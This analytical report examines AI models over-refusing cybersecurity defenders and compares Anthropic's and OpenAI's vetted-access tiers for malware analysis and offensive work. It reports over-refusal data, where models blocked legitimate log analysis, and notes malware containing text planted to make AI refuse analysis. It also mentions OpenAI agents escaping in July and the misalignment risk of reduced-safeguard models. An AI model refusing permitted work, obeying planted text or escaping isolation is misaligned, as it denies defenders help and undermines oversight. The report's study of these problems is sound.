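The models seem to have refused requests mainly because they resembled harmful ones overall, as defenders' requests often do, rather than because they contained particular words. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests a model would refuse, and measured how often each program ranked a refused request above an answered one. A program that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning did so 83% of the time. A program that used only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or claims of permission did so 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

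Surprisingly, students who said they had permission got more refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such a statement may mark a request as sensitive, or resemble the false claims people use in jailbreaks. When they had the statements removed, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, because their description suggests they rewrote only refused requests. Models' answers vary, so some of those requests might have succeeded unchanged on a second try.

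Some of the other figures are based on very few requests. The paper reports a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of permission. Its published percentages imply that about 120 requests contained attack vocabulary and about ten of those also claimed permission, so the 50% represents about five refusals.

The count of refusals was also rough, because a program looked for set phrases such as "could be used for", which can easily appear in a helpful reply. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and classed 35% as refusals, compared with the program's 50%. Not all the requests were clearly defensive, either. One student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and caution about that request isn't obviously wrong.

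The study is still good evidence that models sometimes refused legitimate defenders in 2024, and that malware analysis was one of the tasks they were more likely to refuse. But its exact rates should not be applied to current models. For instance, it recorded no refusals for log analysis, yet two years later a model refused to help Hugging Face analyze logs. This may be because Hugging Face's logs were full of attack code, while a student's question about logs may not contain any.

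Cisco Talos published newer figures in August 2026. Its researchers gave models about 80,000 invented log records and asked them to judge whether the records were real, using the methods of an ordinary investigation. Safeguards blocked Anthropic's Fable in 21 of 31 attempts, even though the researchers' account was already in Anthropic's vetted access programme. After retries, half of the 20 planned reviews were still missing, and the researchers dropped the model from their comparison.

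This was one task with one set of records, so it doesn't show that Fable refuses two thirds of defenders' requests in general. But the task was milder than Hugging Face's, and the refusals still made the model unusable. Other models did much better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed every planned round and took the top six places for accuracy. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had no refusals at its two lower effort settings but five at its highest.

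Even a single model's refusals can be hard to predict. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, security professionals complain that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal another. The security company ESET has also found malware containing text apparently meant to make AI models refuse to analyse it.

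### Who should decide what a defender's model may do

Bianco calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty", and points out that attackers can avoid it. They can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses, or remove the safety training from one that refuses. Defenders therefore need either a fallback for when their usual model refuses or a main model that doesn't refuse at all. He also advises them to track how often their models refuse.

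He wants to keep safeguards but let each organisation set its own limits and temporarily lift some of them, as he argued in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, a newsletter published two days later (Bianco, 2026). A hospital's security team, for example, could let a model examine any malware but forbid it to change anything on the hospital's network.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone’s permission". He also warned that a provider might flag a defender's account in the middle of an attack. His company depends on open models, so he has a business interest in this argument, but his warning about accounts is reasonable. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, concluded from the incident that American models should not refuse tasks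 that Chinese models perform.

Sacks is right that refusing a request protects almost nobody if attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model. But that does not justify removing safeguards for tasks that hosted models do better. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Providers can defend these refusals by saying that they can't tell a defender from an attacker by the request alone, a point Hugging Face also made when it complained about them. Users' explanations don't help much, because an attacker can type the same ones. A model that trusted claims of permission would be easy to fool, so the refusals that Campbell and colleagues found after such claims are more reasonable than they may seem. Providers need evidence from outside the conversation, and vetted access is meant to supply it.

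Providers could still treat some requests more leniently than others. Someone who submits a captured payload and asks what it does already has the payload. An explanation may help an attacker, but usually much less than a new working tool would. Misjudging the user therefore does less harm when the request is for analysis, and a provider could reasonably accept more doubt about the user.

Some security researchers doubt that defenders need AI to withstand such attacks. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins (MalwareTech, 2026) points out that attacks have been automated for decades. In 2003, a program called SQL Slammer reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. He argues that well-known defences can prevent even the fastest attacks, and that none of these defences require AI.

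The Hugging Face break-in partly supports Hutchins. According to noze, it became serious because of ordinary mistakes, such as a shared account with far too much power, and fixing those in advance would not have required a frontier model. But Hutchins is writing about preventing attacks. Once an intruder has carried out thousands of actions, defenders have to work out what they did, and AI clearly saved Hugging Face time on that. Defenders can investigate without AI, but more slowly, and the delay may be tolerable after a small break-in but very damaging after a large one.

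Bianco is right that a security team should have a fallback, but it need not be an open-weight model. In his own company's test, one model completed a task that another mostly refused, which suggests trying a second commercial provider first. The test included no open-weight models, so it can't show whether they would have done the work as well. Security companies are already moving towards using several models. TechTarget describes an alliance of 15 security companies, founded in July 2026, that has proposed a design in which one model can easily replace another.

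### What is lost by moving to open-weight models

A second commercial provider may also refuse, and sending it the logs means sharing them with another company. Running an open-weight model on the defender's own machines avoids both problems but has other drawbacks.

Security teams that want to run their own model need the hardware and staff to do it. Bianco writes that running a leading model in-house is unrealistic for most security teams, which is hard to reconcile with his advice that their AI should at least match what attackers use. A team that downloads a model avoids the cost of developing it but still has to pay to run it. Hugging Face used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 and had engineers who could get it working at short notice. A smaller organisation might do better to check in advance that the company it would hire after a break-in has such a model.

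When an organisation runs a model on its own machines, nobody outside it monitors how staff use the model. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that providers should make strong hosted models widely available and watch for abuse, partly because attackers prefer not to be watched. If safeguards drive honest users away, providers still have to monitor for abuse, while defenders lose access to the best tools. Saxe also wants American companies to release more open-weight models, so he doesn't see monitoring as a reason to keep every model closed.

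Losing the provider's monitoring matters little for a team reading its own logs, but it matters more if an employee could use the model to write malware, or if the model works as an agent with access to live systems. The organisation then has to keep its own records and restrict what the agent can access.

Attackers can already download GLM-5.2, so defenders who use it don't make it more available to them. But the same openness helps attackers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that someone used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In the same month, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and presented it as helpful to defenders, saying that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws.

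GLM-5.2 is also Chinese, which raises a further objection for American companies. A company that comes to depend on a Chinese model could find it slow and costly to replace if the model proved unsafe or the government restricted its use.

Replacing such a model is hard mainly for companies that build it into their products. A team that needs one for a single investigation can delete it afterwards, and if the team runs it on a machine with no internet connection, the model cannot send the logs anywhere. Keeping the machine offline would not help if somebody had trained the model to overlook certain attackers. There is no sign of this in GLM-5.2, but a team that suspects a Chinese intruder would be wise to check important findings by hand or with a model from another country.

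The law could also change. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist in 2025. A defender who plans to rely on one of their models should therefore test a backup beforehand, even if it is less capable.

### Why a refused analysis says little about rebuilding malware

Hugging Face wanted to understand an attack that had already happened, and Cisco Talos wanted a judgement about some logs. Neither asked for a working copy of an attacker's tool. Campbell and colleagues included a few requests to write attack-like programs in their collection but did not measure those separately. None of this evidence shows how often models refuse to rebuild attackers' tools.

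The published rebuilds don't show it either. Claude 4 Opus readily wrote code for Trend Micro in 2025, and Check Point mentioned no refusal when it rebuilt VoidLink. But each was a single trial with a model older than Fable, and researchers whose requests were refused may never have published.

The reasons for allowing the two kinds of request also differ. An investigator may need an answer within hours and is studying code that the attacker already has. A researcher who wants to rebuild a tool can usually wait for a provider to check who they are, and would create a new tool that could escape. The refusals at Hugging Face are a good reason to make analysis easier, but they don't justify letting any self-described defender generate malware.

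Investigating an attack and rebuilding the attacker's tools are not entirely separate. To read the agent's messages, Hugging Face had to work out how the agent encoded them and reproduce that method, a small and harmless part of the attacker's system. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group told InternetUA that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. That can require writing an exploit, which providers have much better reason to restrict than reproducing an encoding method.

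A defender who uses a fallback model is responsible for separating the analysis of attackers' tools from rebuilding them. A model that never refuses to decode an attacker's program will probably not refuse to write one either, so a company that installs it for emergencies can also use it to rebuild malware. The company should decide beforehand who may use the model and for what purpose. Anyone handling an incident could be allowed to analyse captured files, while a request for working malware could require a written reason and a second person's approval.

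## How Anthropic and OpenAI exempt vetted researchers

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has to write its own rules for using it, while the provider of a hosted model sets the rules for its customers and can relax them for people it has vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this for security work, but approval for one kind of work doesn't cover every other kind.

### Where Claude Fable 5's rules divide a rebuild

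When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale in the summer of 2026, it published a list of what the model's classifiers should and should not block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Reverse engineering malware, analysing logs, responding to an incident | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
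| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
| Prohibited | Developing, improving, modifying or debugging malware; setting up servers to control it | Block |

Anthropic prohibits activities it thinks help attackers far more than they help defenders. It admits that defenders regularly use some of them, such as methods for evading detection, but blocks those too because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

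Regeneration can start in the benign category and end in the prohibited one. Intezer's agents turned a finished backdoor back into source code, which is reverse engineering. If a researcher then asks a model why the recovered code crashes, that is debugging malware. Anthropic doesn't say where between those two requests the classifier should intervene. A rebuild also involves a lot of half-finished code, which is harder to classify than a written explanation of a function, which is clearly analysis, or a program that runs, which is clearly development.

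Check Point's experiment would have crossed the line much earlier, moving from analysis of VoidLink's plans to development as soon as the model wrote code. Trend Micro's team imitated a backdoor and a loader, both kinds of malware that Anthropic names. Even a request for VoidLink's web dashboard, the most harmless part of the framework, might count as building infrastructure for an attack if the user explained what it was for.

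RiskSense's rebuild of EternalBlue would have fallen into the milder high-risk category because it was an exploit. Exploits can do serious damage, as WannaCry showed, but testers need them for their daily work, and they become less useful to attackers as people install the patch.

Anthropic deliberately designed its classifiers to err toward blocking, so they don't always produce these intended results. Under this "safety margin", a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, knowing that it would block some benign work. When Fable 5 launched in June, it passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A malware analyst whose request looked suspicious might still have got an answer, but from a weaker model.

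### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Researchers who need more than this can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. In July 2026 it had one level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* told approved users that they could do high-risk dual-use work, but that prohibited work, such as writing ransomware, would stay blocked. In October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos, its strongest line of models for cybersecurity.

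The programme does not cover Fable, but its members lose little as a result. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so an approved researcher gets nearly the same abilities as the public does, with permission to use more of them.

**Defense Access** is for malware analysis, incident response, detection engineering (writing and testing rules that recognise attacks) and checking whether reported flaws are real. Organisations can apply, and so can individuals on a paid plan. An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details, describes its security work and confirms that it protects its accounts. There is no default limit on the number of users, but an individual's approval covers only that person. Anthropic aims to answer within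 two days.

**Red Team Access** adds adversary emulation, offensive tool development, exploit development and authorised penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. They must run background checks, use devices they control and restrict outgoing network connections. A security firm also needs at least one proof of its standing in its own name, for instance:

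- a testing accreditation;
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams;
- a recent credit for finding a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

A smaller firm that has none of these can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its testing services, employs at least two certified testers and can supply a recent redacted report, work statement or client reference. In-house and government teams have separate criteria, which include naming the team's leader and confirming that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

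**Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and transfers between banks, and for research into the most severe techniques. It allows up to 25 users. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target time for the review. A power company does not qualify automatically, because most of its defensive work fits in the lowest tier.

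Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Malware development is not on this list, although it was on Fable's. But the list is not complete, and Anthropic's general usage policy still applies.

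Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can watch for misuse, although organisations already exempt from this requirement can keep their exemption for internal work. For Mythos models, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default, and staff can review what automated monitors flag. Researchers should therefore remove victims' passwords and documents from captured material, as far as possible, before giving it to a hosted model.

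Approval also covers only internal work. A firm that wants to use the models for customers needs separate approval for each service or product. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model, and customers receive only finished results that the staff have reviewed. Under Defense Access, a firm can also apply to offer a defensive product that customers use themselves, as long as the customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

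### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described a pilot that would verify users' identities and reduce friction for defenders, but would still prevent "malware creation or deployment".

In April OpenAI added higher levels of verification and a model for vetted users, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations.

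The rules became more detailed in May. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), approved defenders could analyse malware and reverse engineer finished programs. The safeguards would continue to block stealth, persistence (surviving a restart or a clean-up) and malware deployment. Those restrictions would make it hard to rebuild a tool like VoidLink, which was built to hide on a machine and stay there. But OpenAI now mentioned only deploying malware, not creating it.

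The current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from August. They differ in how they handle two layers of safeguards. The outer layer consists of systems that screen requests, and the inner layer is the model's training to refuse some of them. At launch, Blue removed the outer layer for GPT-5.6 Sol, then a general-purpose flagship. Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

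OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting round a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share that each model completed:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
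| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer layer made almost no difference on these tasks, because the model itself refused nearly all of them. The test consisted of offensive work and Blue is for defence, so the results don't show whether Blue is useful for its intended purpose. OpenAI published no similar figures for malware analysis, though most defenders would find those more useful.

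The test also measured whether the models responded, not whether their answers worked. OpenAI's description mentions no request to rebuild malware. The closest published example was a request for a program that accesses protected browser data on a Mac, which password-stealing malware also does. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, so Red apparently allows at least some code that a criminal could use unchanged.

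By late November, OpenAI's rules depended on the model as well as the user's tier. OpenAI lists malware analysis, detection engineering and incident response under the Blue tier, and "advanced, authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research" under Red. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Even Red users need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which came out on November 5.

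Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and use a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Red is for organisations, although OpenAI says it may make exceptions for some individuals. An organisation must first pass a business check by the verification company Persona. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI then reviews the organisation's suitability and decides on Red separately. The review may consider the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is much vaguer than Anthropic's list of accreditations and certificates.

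OpenAI bans cyber abuse in both tiers, defining it as compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. This includes dual-use work done with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. Unlike Fable's categories, which mainly cover what people ask a model to make, OpenAI's definition mainly covers what people do to systems.

### The two programmes side by side

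| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tier for malware analysis | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Tier for offensive work | Red Team Access; Specialized Access for critical systems | Daybreak Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| What individuals can apply for | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| What individuals must provide | Photo ID and possibly a selfie | Identity check and hardware security key |
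| What firms need for offensive work | Outside proof of their standing, background checks and other security controls | Business check, suitability review and single sign-on |
| User limit | None by default, then 75 and 25 | No published number; administrators choose from approved users |
| Newest models in the lower tier | Mythos 5.2 with relaxed safeguards | GPT-6.2 models with standard safeguards |
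| Data retention | Required unless the organisation is exempt | Zero retention needs a separate arrangement |
| Work for clients | Separate approval for each service or product | Separate partner programme |

An individual malware analyst probably gets more from Anthropic's lower tier, because it includes the company's strongest cyber model. OpenAI has two advantages for organisations. Blue may be enough for a team with no interest in offensive work, and OpenAI's partner programme lets approved security companies build the models into services they sell.

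Researchers who buy a model through another company still have to go through the developer's vetting. Customers who use Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud services have to apply to Anthropic, and on one of Google's platforms they must also agree to share data with Anthropic. Customers who use OpenAI's models through Amazon need OpenAI's approval. Neither approval covers another developer's models, so a researcher who would rather use Google's Gemini has to check Google's terms.

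### Two applicants with the same captured tool

Suppose an independent researcher and a security firm each obtain an attacker's plans and part of the source code for a new backdoor. Both want a working copy to see whether antivirus products would catch the next version.

The researcher gets Defense Access and Daybreak Blue. Both allow a model to explain the captured code, work out how the backdoor receives its orders and draft rules for detecting it. The researcher could probably also ask for harmless test data, such as a made-up log of what the backdoor would do. Asking for the missing parts of the backdoor, however, is a request for development. Anthropic puts offensive tool development in a tier that individuals cannot apply for, and OpenAI reserves its more permissive models for Red, so both would probably refuse.

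Forming a company would not help for at least a year, because Anthropic wants small testing firms to have been registered that long and to employ two certified testers. The researcher could instead pass the material to an approved firm or run an open-weight model, which needs no approval. So the refusal mainly keeps the researcher from using the best models.

The security firm has a much better chance. It applies for Red Team Access with an accreditation and the required promises about its staff and machines. Adversary emulation and offensive tool development together nearly describe rebuilding an attacker's tool. Testing the firm's own antivirus product is internal work, but the firm would need further approval if a client had asked for the copy.

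Anthropic's Red Team Access is an imperfect fit for companies like Check Point and Intezer, which rebuild captured malware. Anthropic says the programme is for penetration testing firms and in-house teams "whose core work is offensive", and these companies mostly work on defence. They may still qualify, since the list of evidence has an entry for cybersecurity firms in general. But a company can add only people from the team named in its application, so a malware analyst on a different team from the company's approved red team could not use its access.

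A university laboratory would have a similar problem. It can apply as an organisation, but most of the evidence Anthropic asks for concerns breaking into systems, which is a different skill from containing a dangerous program. For rebuilding an attacker's tool, a description of the laboratory's isolated network and a record of how it has stored malware before would be more useful evidence than a penetration testing certificate.

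OpenAI's rules are less clear about the firm's case. Red covers controlled vulnerability research and security assessments. A backdoor is neither a vulnerability nor an assessment, though testers often use one during an assessment. The firm would do best to describe the rebuild in its application and keep OpenAI's reply. With both companies, a model may refuse work that the tier allows, so a single refusal would not prove that the rules forbid it.

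### What the rules leave unclear

Neither company mentions regeneration by name, and their general terms are ambiguous. Anthropic's "offensive tool development" could mean any tool for an authorised attack, including a close copy of a spy group's backdoor, or only the kind of tool that testers normally write for themselves. In July the programme left prohibited uses blocked, and Anthropic has not said publicly that Red Team Access now lifts the ban on malware development. The inclusion of adversary emulation suggests that it does to some extent, since imitating an attacker's tools can require code that behaves like malware.

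It is also unclear whether OpenAI still bans all malware creation, as it did in February. Its newer definition of abuse would permit a rebuild that runs only on the researcher's own machines, because that compromises no one else's system. But OpenAI has not said that the new definition replaced the old ban.

Daybreak's rules on authorisation also leave it unclear which captured material researchers may analyse. Users must own or operate the systems and data they work on, or have explicit permission to test or analyse them. Nobody who studies captured malware has its author's permission, but OpenAI can't mean to require that, because it lists malware analysis as a use of Blue. The victim's permission would probably be enough for files found on the victim's machine. Files from a server that an attacker left open are a harder case, and German law may treat them differently depending on how the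 researcher got in.

The rules give even less guidance on publication. Anthropic counts a researcher's independent coordinated disclosure as internal use, but such disclosure concerns software flaws, not rebuilt tools. OpenAI forbids members from sharing their access with outsiders but doesn't specify what may be done with the files the model writes. Researchers should not treat permission to make a tool as permission to release it, or to release the prompts and plans that produced it. Both companies relax their safeguards because they have vetted the researcher, but anything the researcher posts online can reach people nobody has vetted.

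Anthropic's reasoning about risk supports keeping rebuilt tools private. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model is riskier than receiving a specific output, such as a patch or an alert. That is true of patches, but someone who receives a working backdoor can do harm without access to the model.

### Approved users who still cannot work

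Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates by August 2026. Both companies warn that their models may still block permitted work even after approving a researcher. As of July, Anthropic also expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

It is hard to say how often either happens. Cisco Talos had a vetted account when Fable refused much of its log test, but the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet at the time, so the approval may have had no effect on Fable. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well vetted access works where it applies.

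Some refusals happen because an account is set up incorrectly. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off after approval. An administrator has to enable it for the right people or projects, and some users must then turn it on for each request. This is a sensible precaution, because a company's ordinary staff do not need relaxed safeguards. But it means that an investigator who gets a refusal during a break-in may not know whether to rephrase the question, call an administrator or use another model.

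Users can lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI acknowledges that a technical problem in its verification process led it to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue. It told them to reapply but did not guarantee that they would get back in. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on the company's forum, one user wrote that they had been approved for more than a month, lost access and were then judged ineligible. Another described losing access on August 19 while using the model for their work. These accounts are unconfirmed, but they are consistent with OpenAI's admission. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind the result.

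Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is quick for a routine application but slow during an attack. Hugging Face did most of its analysis in about three days, so a team that waits until a break-in to apply may be approved after most of the work is done. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

### Stolen and misused accounts

Both companies have tightened login security because an account with relaxed safeguards is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one. OpenAI made hardware keys compulsory for individuals in the autumn of 2026, since users can be tricked into typing a password into a fake website but can't give away a physical key that way. On December 15, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys (codes that let software use a model) for Defense Access. Until then, these keys must expire within seven days, so a thief could use a stolen one for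 a week at most.

Login security doesn't stop an approved person from misusing their own account. Anthropic relies on background checks and a limit on users in its higher tiers, and both companies monitor what members do. Monitoring is difficult because members' legitimate requests look like attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 10,000 approved accounts are being misused, and that a monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 9 misused accounts and about 100 legitimate ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be right. Someone then has to review each case, and a hasty reviewer may suspend a defender in the middle of an investigation.

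Careful vetting makes this easier by reducing the number of bad accounts. But if it cut them from 10 to one, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, and reviewers might stop taking the flags seriously. The companies could make flags more accurate by asking members to declare their projects beforehand. A firm that had declared a plan to rebuild a particular backdoor would attract less suspicion when it did so, and a thief using its account for something else would be easier to spot.

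OpenAI says that models with reduced safeguards may themselves do harm, either through misuse or through misalignment, where they act against their users' intentions. It recommends keeping them isolated from the open internet and sensitive systems, and testing that isolation regularly. A laboratory that rebuilds malware should already be doing this, but the advice matters more since OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

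### Small teams and defenders outside the United States

The first 17 companies OpenAI named as Trusted Access participants included eight large banks and investment firms, along with Cisco, Oracle and NVIDIA. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) also announced grants to smaller security firms from a $10 million fund. The list of participants was partly publicity, and companies tend to put big names first in such announcements. OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened their lower tiers to individuals. OpenAI now offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak*, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

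Credits pay for using a model but do not make anyone eligible for a higher tier. The restrictions on offensive work most affect independent malware researchers and new firms, some of whom are as skilled as the staff of an accredited company. Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to favour organisations, which have more to lose from misusing their access and can supervise the people who have it. But both could let individuals qualify for a higher tier, for example through a sponsor who takes responsibility for the work.

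Location can matter as much as size. Daybreak is not available everywhere, and OpenAI does not approve people in regions where its identity checks do not work. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user from Saudi Arabia, which is on OpenAI's list of supported countries, reported about ten failed attempts to verify their identity with an ID card and a passport, though the cause may have been a technical fault. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that the required keys may also be hard to get in some countries, which would exclude people OpenAI did not mean to exclude.

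Anthropic has been more open about political reasons for refusing access. In October it listed factors that might count against an organisation, including the laws of the country where the organisation operates, the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access, and having mainly military, intelligence or police customers. The December version of the same page omits this list and leaves unclear whether Anthropic still applies it. These risks are real, because a government could order a local firm to use its account for spying. But refusing access on these grounds punishes defenders for laws they did not write, and those defenders may face more attacks from their own or neighbouring governments than an American bank does.

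The US government also has influence over the programme. When the government imposed export controls in the summer, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 for its existing customers and later restored it, with the government's approval, for a set of US organisations. The joint review for Specialized Access makes sense for American power grids, but a foreign grid operator has to accept that US officials will help decide whether it can use the best available model to test its own defences. Anthropic has said it intends to include more organisations abroad, and one expansion of Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

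### Who decides who counts as a defender

OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Any programme that admits some applicants and rejects others picks winners and losers to some degree. Axios reported that organisations had lobbied Anthropic for two months to get access to Mythos Preview, and argued that AI companies now help decide which security firms can offer the most advanced services.

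Both companies also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which searches customers' code for flaws, and OpenAI sells similar tools under the Daybreak name. A security company that competes with these products has to ask a rival for access and describe its own service in the application. The published criteria do not mention competition, and a provider that treated its rivals badly would lose large customers. But outsiders cannot check how either company applies its criteria, especially when it gives no reasons for a refusal.

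OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, does not fill this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* notes that the framework deals with how capable a model is and leaves the choice of users to the access programme. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days after delaying Astra, a more capable model, because of Astra's hacking abilities. The two decisions are consistent, because GPT-5.6-Cyber was below the critical threshold, but the framework does not cover which firms should have had it.

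The providers have a reasonable claim to decide which researchers to exempt because they can see how people use their models and can cut off an account within minutes. Governments would probably be slower, and would favour their own countries' defenders. Professional bodies are a better source of independent judgement. Anthropic already relies on them in part when it accepts a testing accreditation or membership of FIRST as evidence, and OpenAI could do the same.

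Two further changes would make the decisions easier to trust. The companies could publish how many applicants they reject in each tier and country, with the main reasons, and let an outside panel hear appeals. Anthropic has had a form for reporting wrong decisions, but its own staff judge the reports. The panel would need people who understand malware research, since the hardest appeals would come from analysts who have never run a penetration test but can show that they need a working copy of a dangerous tool.
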